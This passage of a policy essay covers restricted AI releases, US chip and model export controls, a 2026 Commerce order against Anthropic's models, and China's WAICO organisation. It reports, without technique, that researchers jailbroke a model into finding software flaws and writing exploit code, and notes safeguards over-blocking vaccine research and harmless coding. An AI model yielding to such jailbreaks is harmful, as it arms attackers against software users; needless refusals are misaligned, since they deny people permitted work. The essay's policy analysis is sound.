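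Foreign access proved fragile. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June order cut off ENISA, while some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview version. Washington first allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026).

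In August Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without sharing the model itself. Business customers can have it scan their own code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot give it other instructions. A person has to approve each repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

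Since October, vetted individuals and organisations have been able to apply for direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and checking flaws | Proof of identity and basic account security |
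| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks | Background checks, stricter security and evidence of professional skill |
| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | The Red Team security conditions, managed devices and a review with the US government |

By late November 2026, Mythos 5.2 was available only through programmes like this one. The public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is therefore staging the removal of safeguards, which it can do only because it keeps the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone all of the model's capabilities at once.

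OpenAI also restricts access to its models' advanced hacking abilities. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions.

### The case for wider access

Countries without access may be unable to defend themselves. They benefit indirectly from staged release, because a fix that Microsoft writes with the help of Mythos also reaches its customers in Malawi. But no Glasswing partner is likely to check software that a local contractor wrote for Malawi's tax office. The office could pay to have Mythos scan it, if the government were willing to send its code to an American company. It could also run an open model such as GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An open model that helps attackers can therefore also be the best defence available to a country outside the programme.

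Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on transferring AI could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Access alone would not close that gap, since an office with nobody to repair software flaws can do little with a list of 500 of them. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access to frontier AI with institutional capacity. Anthropic's conditions also favour countries that already have this capacity. A security firm applying for the Red Team tier needs recognised credentials or, if it is small, at least two certified testers and proof of recent work.

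A second argument for wider access is that concentrated control is itself dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the American government helps review applications for the top tier. A foreign electricity company would need permission from a potential adversary's government to test its own defences fully. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes how the June order drew attention to this kind of control.

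Control at a single point can also fail all at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation "brittle" for this reason and favours spreading defences across society. A single theft of the model weights could defeat nonproliferation entirely, whereas many well-patched networks do not all fail together.

Defenders of staged release can reply that a delay of several months is much less oppressive than a permanent ban. This is convincing for a single model, but each new model starts another delay, so the same companies and their chosen partners always have the newest capabilities. Rotating some early-access places to organisations in other countries, or letting an independent body hear appeals, would reduce this advantage without publishing the weights.

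The third argument is that most uses that help poor countries develop do not need the newest dangerous capabilities. Grace, the Malawian bookkeeper, needs help with letters, ledgers and maize prices. Judging by Anthropic's figures for its latest model, safeguards need not make a model much less useful to ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

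These are the developer's own results, and one set of tasks cannot represent all of science. The safeguards also burden users in security and biology more than others, because they can block legitimate work such as vaccine research. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists, but it helps only those who can pass it. Still, this argument weakens the case for withholding a whole model because of a few of its functions, provided the developer hosts the model itself.

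### Deciding what can wait

Delaying a model's release helps only if the model gives attackers something they do not already have and defenders can use the extra time. Evidence that the model is capable does not show that both conditions hold.

Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can measure what a model adds, but they need current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. If a developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators should also test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. For hacking, the most useful missing evidence is how models perform against networks with active defenders, and AISI is now adding such defenders to its simulations. If a model succeeds only on undefended networks, basic security work may be needed more than restrictions.

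Governments also need to know how fast defenders are patching their systems. They could track what share of hospitals, banks and power companies have installed a patch, and estimate how soon another developer is likely to release an equivalent model. A developer that is delaying a model's release could then end the delay when a set share of systems has been patched, instead of on an arbitrary date.

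Suppose that releasing a model today would lead to $2 billion of damage from attacks, and that waiting five months for repairs would reduce this to $500 million. If people without access lose $100 million of benefits a month, the delay costs them $500 million but prevents $1.5 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile overall. But if another developer publishes an equally capable model after one month, the last four months of delay may protect hardly anyone. If the developer can offer everything except hacking in the meantime, waiting costs much less.

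By these standards, a developer could share translation, bookkeeping and crop advice immediately, because they give attackers little and a delay would not help anyone prepare. It should delay sharing the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software to give organisations time to repair them, provided they are actually doing so. The evidence on practical help in a biology laboratory is too old to decide either way.

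## How the United States restricts and grants access

A developer can delay access to a dangerous capability by not offering it, but a government has to impose the delay. The US government has mostly used export controls, a tool designed for goods that cross a border. It has tried to apply them to chips, chips that foreigners rent in data centres abroad, model weights, and models that users reach over the internet. At the same time, it is trying to persuade the rest of the world to buy American AI.

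### The official aims

The Trump administration published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan calls for the United States to export its "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argues that allies who cannot buy American systems will turn to rivals. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. An executive order the same month created an export programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages, including servers, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government supports the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy.

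The State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping modelled on an alliance, in December 2025. Its members agree to work together to secure minerals, chip factories and data centres, so that they depend less on suppliers who might cut them off. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the early signatories. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

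American officials do not want an international body to decide who gets AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption. The United States objects to giving an outside body authority, but it still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, as did China.

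This position has a good practical case behind it. An American company can connect a hospital to its model within weeks, without first needing agreement among governments with opposing interests, as an international body would. But the hospital then depends on the US government not to cut off its access.

### Chips

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over them under its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with certain American technology. A chip covered by the rule remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

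The first version of the control depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with one based on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Since November 2023, suppliers have also needed a licence to sell to a company headquartered in China, wherever its office or data centre is. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI.

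In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set up a worldwide system for controlling chip exports. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes these as countries exempt from licensing, those whose applications BIS would presume to approve, and those, such as China, whose applications it would presume to refuse. Only 18 countries were in the first tier, and BIS would have limited how much computing power most of the others could import. The rule would have let American chips spread while tracking where they went, but friendly governments would also have seen the quotas as a sign that Washington's trust in them was limited.

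The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The older controls on China stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules. Washington was therefore trying to limit China's chip sales abroad as well as its purchases from Americans.

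Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy some advanced chips, and since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. It requires exporters to certify that American buyers have enough of the chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

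Compliance with all these rules depends heavily on what sellers find out about buyers. A seller asks who owns the customer, where the chips will go and who will use them. A dishonest buyer can use a front company in a third country and resell the chips. A company can also evade the controls by having a factory make a restricted chip under a false description. Factories must therefore presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless there is acceptable evidence otherwise.

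Some buyers may have thought their purchases were legal. After BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies disagreed about whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such purchases had required a licence since 2023 and still did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) cites an anonymous industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped this way. BIS let data centres keep running the chips they had already installed.

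### Chips rented in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting a cluster in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished weights. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the diffusion rule, that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was one of the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

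BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies headquartered in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo. These include Russia and Iran, but also some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

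The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000. About 750 H100s reach the limit. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

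Under the assumptions in the earlier health ministry example, 750 chips could serve about 470,000 people and would cost about $13 million a year to rent. A Chinese start-up could therefore still serve a fair number of customers abroad without its data centre needing a licence, but the limit is far too low for training a frontier model.

To keep buyers from getting round the limit by splitting a large order between several sites, the rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites connected so that they work as one. This should stop a company from spreading one training run across several sites. It would be harder to stop the company from serving customers in different countries through separate, unconnected rentals.

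The supplier must collect records showing how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses, BIS will presume the supplier knew about any forbidden use. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content, such as the next video in an app, is exempt.

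Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence for every customer, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported monthly, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This helps spread American systems, but it leaves Malaysians renting computing power from American companies.

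Pax Silica has not protected its members from these controls. Singapore is one of the five countries, and Holland & Knight report that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences unless every party is preapproved. They add that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Membership doesn't prevent chip smuggling, so Washington has a reason to treat members unequally. But each exception makes the alliance less attractive to governments deciding whether to join.

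Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Critics had faulted Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures. Some in Congress want to go further by putting controls on remote access into law. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2026, and on 12 November three committee chairmen asked for it to be included in the annual defence bill.

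### Model weights

The diffusion rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models because export licensing can't control a file that is already public. BIS never enforced the control, and the November rule formally abolished it. The federal government now has very detailed rules for the chips used to train and run frontier models, but no standing licence requirement designed for the models themselves.

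One defence of this choice is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. Another is that chips are easier to count. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect, such as a machine with a serial number. A licence requirement would not stop a thief from copying weights onto a few disks.

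| Point of control | Who needed a licence in early December 2026 | Who checks | How someone might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers to China and over 40 other countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere | Sellers vet buyers, and laboratories test chips approved for China | Front companies, resale, false descriptions of chip designs |
| Chips rented abroad | Suppliers of data centres that give Chinese companies more than the set limit | Data centres vet customers and suppliers check their records | Hidden ownership, separate small rentals |
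| Model weights | Nobody, under any rule written for weights | Developers guard their own files | Theft |
| Hosted access | Nobody, unless the Commerce Department writes to a developer | Developers check accounts | False identities, accounts borrowed from Americans |

### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department first used its power over hosted models against Anthropic, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

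The government learned of the report within days. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent about the report. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had declined. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

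Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain in the letter why a risk from a few intelligence services required a ban on every foreigner, including British doctors and Anthropic's Canadian or Indian engineers.

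Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show where someone is but not their nationality. Many users also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a firm could break such an order if a foreign employee used a sales program that passed requests to the model.

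The department sent an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters fairly often to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. The department also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

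It is doubtful whether using a hosted model is an export, because a user in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives only text, while the weights stay on the server. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could instead treat each answer as the export, but notes that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify which answers would contain controlled technology. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had completed the interagency review and public notice required before controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

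The government has a reasonable answer in substance, if not necessarily in law. A spy can use a model on someone else's server to break into a network without ever having the weights, so a control that covered only the weights would miss most of the danger. Lawfare considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face.

Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

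*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes later tests in which several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 because of the Amazon report kept nothing from Chinese intelligence that it couldn't get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a financial interest in the outcome, since it was losing revenue while its models were off. The UK's AISI had also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many dangerous abilities at once, so an official could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than about the one Amazon reported.

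Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and compute for joint research, and help with common industry standards.

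The letter had prohibited foreign access to Fable 5, but none of these changes kept foreigners from using it. In practice, the order pressured a company to change its safeguards. The government got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. A developer that knows Commerce can send such a letter has good reason to agree to a request.

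### Allies and "trusted partners"

Allied politicians mostly treated the June order as a question of dependence. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, two leading politicians on the right, described the order as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as the French developer Mistral AI.

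*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it inconsistent that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China but would not let the British use an American model. Others blamed Anthropic's marketing. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release."

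The G7 leaders met in France a few days later and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the summit for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web. This would make the most capable models a club good for a group of governments, and Washington would decide which governments could join.

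A club is easier to enforce than a ban by nationality, because a developer can check whether a hospital is on a list much more easily than it can check the passport of everyone who works there. Lutnick used such a list when he let Mythos 5 return, but every organisation on it was American. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners, some of which it had vetted before the order. Trusted status will be worth having for allies only if Washington cannot suspend it overnight. It would help if Washington promised to act against a dangerous user before restricting a whole country.

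A club also excludes most of the world. The G7 did not consult poorer countries about who would count as trusted, and Grace in Malawi would presumably not be one of the first members. Her exclusion would matter a great deal to her if the club covered every new model, and less if it covered only advanced hacking tools.

### Has the policy worked?

By its own aims, the policy should slow China's progress and increase the use of American systems elsewhere.

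Chinese developers have complained that chip controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The controls presumably explain part of this gap, but American companies were also spending far more, and nobody can observe how much compute China would have bought without the controls.

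The controls' effect on models is harder to see. Four years after the first controls, Chinese models trail the American frontier by only about seven months on average. This does not show that the controls failed, since the lag might have been even shorter without them. If distillation offsets much of America's compute advantage, as the Institute for Progress estimated, tighter chip controls would leave much of the problem unsolved.

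Evasion also makes any test of the policy less reliable. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. No one has independently confirmed this. If it is true, the companies may have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and the November rule directly addresses only renting.

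If that rule cut China's compute by a quarter, Chinese research would slow by about 14%, according to a rough calculation based on Parrack's estimate of how much compute speeds up research. A year's progress would then take almost 14 months, and China's lag would grow by roughly two months a year. The rule probably couldn't do much more than this, because BIS may approve some licences and Chinese companies can rent compute below the limit. They could also protect their research by serving fewer customers.

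Critics argue that restrictions push buyers towards rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang wanted permission to sell more, so he had a motive to cite these figures, but some of the lost customers very likely went to Huawei. Each sale gives Huawei money and experience it can use to develop its next chip.

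Outside China the evidence is thinner. The French and British reactions to the June order show anger but no cancelled contracts. A European hospital that decided in June to rely less on American models could take years to make the change, so early sales figures would miss much of the effect. People in Africa use DeepSeek more than people elsewhere do, but they might do so even without American restrictions, because it is free. Still, the June order gave every foreign customer a concrete reason to keep a second supplier.

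Defenders of the chip controls can accept most of this and still think the controls are worthwhile. If, for example, the controls cost American companies $10 billion a year in profit and delay China by two months a year, each month of delay costs $5 billion, less than 1% of annual American defence spending. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of military power would pay many times more. The actual cost may also be lower, because advanced chips are often scarce, and a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in Shanghai may go to a buyer in Texas at much the same price. China's government had already made mastery of high-end chips a national goal and would have supported Huawei anyway.

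The defence of the chip controls holds only if they cause a real delay and that time is used, for example to repair software before anyone can use Chinese models to attack it. It also weakens as Huawei's chips improve. If Chinese buyers could get equally good chips at home, the controls would still lose US chipmakers those sales but would not delay China.

The same reasoning gives much less support to the June order. Chip controls mainly affect China, and the United States accepts lost sales to slow a rival. The order affected allies and Americans, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. It lasted only 18 days, which was too short to change China's position much, but it showed foreign governments that Washington could do it again.

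## China's offer of AI as an international public good

Sixteen days after Washington lifted its order on Anthropic's models, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the founding agreement of WAICO, a new international organisation. The order had given foreign governments a reason to want a second supplier, but China had been preparing its offer since 2023. The offer includes WAICO, policy documents, a few specific pledges and the models that Chinese companies let anyone download.

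### From principles to pledges

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. It set out these principles without committing any money. A year later, in the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, the government promised to help developing countries get what they lack, such as infrastructure, skills and data, but did not say how much it would spend.

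China proposed a world AI organisation (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The same day, a conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. English translations differ on whether the plan describes AI as an international public good or only as a potential one. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI "can also be an international public good", while Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that it is one. In September 2025, Xi said that AI "should be" one. According to Xiong (2026), an essayist sympathetic to WAICO, Xi used the weaker "can" wording in July 2026, so the September change doesn't seem to have lasted.

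On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government launched a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was then speeding up its preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties to join. As its title suggests, the white paper is about global governance in general, and governments cannot tell from an open invitation what they would get by joining.

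Xi was more specific in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026), a Xinhua report, lists three pledges for developing countries: 5,000 training opportunities over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi also committed China to providing international public goods "relating to AI". This promise is easier to keep than one to make AI itself a public good, because training courses could count towards it while the best models stay closed.

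China's economic planning agency published a cooperation plan the same day. Xiong describes its eight "actions", one of which promotes AI in science, manufacturing, health care, education, agriculture and government. Officials in a farm ministry could fairly easily say what would count as an improvement, such as an earlier drought forecast. They would still need to know who would pay for the system, for how long, and whether they could keep it if relations with Beijing worsened.

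In these texts, "public good" usually appears alongside a reference to benefiting mankind or all humanity. Chinese officials, like UN officials, use the term to describe who should benefit. Only some parts of the offer also meet economists' definition of a public good.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists all the first signatories. Ten are African, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, and twelve are Asian, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan. The other seven are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. No member of the G7 or the EU signed that day, and neither did India or the United Arab Emirates, which had joined Pax Silica earlier in the year.

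Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One more signature brought the total to 38, the number China's foreign ministry gave in November.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's members aim to make AI available to all, narrow the gap in access between countries, create fair conditions for developing it, and deal with its risks together. The organisation may work only on civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need something with countries that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. These tasks mostly bring governments together, and none obliges a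 member to give another member models, chips or money.

A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a Council meeting. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The table shows the fewest votes that could pass a decision if only the minimum number of members attended and all of them voted.

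| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed to pass a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras's figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 and one vote for an organisation of three are too low, because 13 out of 20 and one out of two both fall short of two-thirds. His worry about a very small WAICO is still reasonable, since two governments could run one with three members.

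Fewer than half of the members (18 of 38) could decide for everyone. China has no veto under these rules, and would need eight other members to vote with it to block a decision at the smallest possible meeting.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which charges richer countries more. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. Magliveras mentions no budget. In the earlier example of a health ministry, running one model for ten million people cost about $280 million a year. Split equally among the 38 members, that would be more than $7 million each, which Laos or Lesotho could hardly afford. To supply computing power on a large scale, WAICO will need to get most of the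 money from China or from companies.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first country to approve it. Its legislature did so on 6 November, as 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for Russia's decree, so Клерк.ру may have confused the two. Unless a third country had also ratified the agreement by then, WAICO did not yet legally exist.

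WAICO is independent of the UN, though one of its tasks is to help align global rules with the UN's own process. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly exclude it from its own discussions. But the tasks he lists, aligning standards and building consensus, fall well short of a power to bind a member that voted against a rule.

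### Training places, centres and storm warnings

Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about eight per country if spread evenly over 130 developing countries. The earlier example of connecting AI to 5,000 hospitals would need tens of thousands of people. If each trainee taught 20 colleagues at home, the programme could reach 100,000 people, but a two-day seminar would not prepare anyone to do that. Xi's pledge covers "training and seminar programs" without specifying their length.

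A commentator in Huxiu, a Chinese business site, argues that the number of people trained matters less than whether they build teams, adapt AI to local industries and help write rules after they return.

China plans to set up the application centres with the BRICS group, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean. A centre could be an office that helps clinics adapt software, or a showroom for Chinese products. The Huxiu commentator wants the centres to go beyond demonstrations and solve local problems with data, computing power and language.

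The weather-warning system is called MAZU, after a sea goddess whom people along China's coast have long asked for protection. It could do a lot of good at little cost. If it gave the weather service in Mozambique, one of WAICO's founders, six more hours' notice of a cyclone, fishing crews could stay ashore and families could reach higher ground. But the forecast would depend on readings from local weather stations, and someone would have to get the warning to villages where the power may already be out. The Huxiu commentator therefore proposes judging MAZU by whether it suits local data and hazards, whether emergency services use it, and whether it keeps running after the foreign team leaves.

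Xi made these pledges less than five months before early December 2026, so a lack of results by then would not mean that China had broken them. There is little public evidence of delivery yet. On 9 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the ratification. Its spokesman mentioned the 38 members and practical cooperation with the Global South but gave no figures for people trained, centres opened or countries using MAZU, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily), in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), praised China for ratifying in under four months, but ratification was a decision by China's own legislature and does not show whether the pledges are being delivered.

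Outsiders could check whether China had delivered what it offered if the government published the length of each course, the trainees' home countries, the centres' budgets, and the date each weather service began using MAZU. A second check a year later would show whether the systems were still running.

### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies have already delivered the open-weight models. A developer in Kampala can download one of Alibaba's Qwen models for free, without an account or an agreement between governments, and keep it even if Chinese policy changes.

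Xinhua reports that users have downloaded China's open models more than 10 billion times. That exceeds the number of people on Earth, so the figure must include repeated and automated downloads. Counting derivatives gives a better idea of use. A derivative is a model made by changing an existing one, for example by training it further on medical notes or another language. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that the Qwen family has more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, followed by Google's models with 83,000. Many derivatives are experiments that nobody else uses, so the gap is better evidence of which models developers like to build on than of how much each family is used.

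Munga, who studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that these developers are not "choosing China". Her main example is Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. The developer could train them to handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read well.

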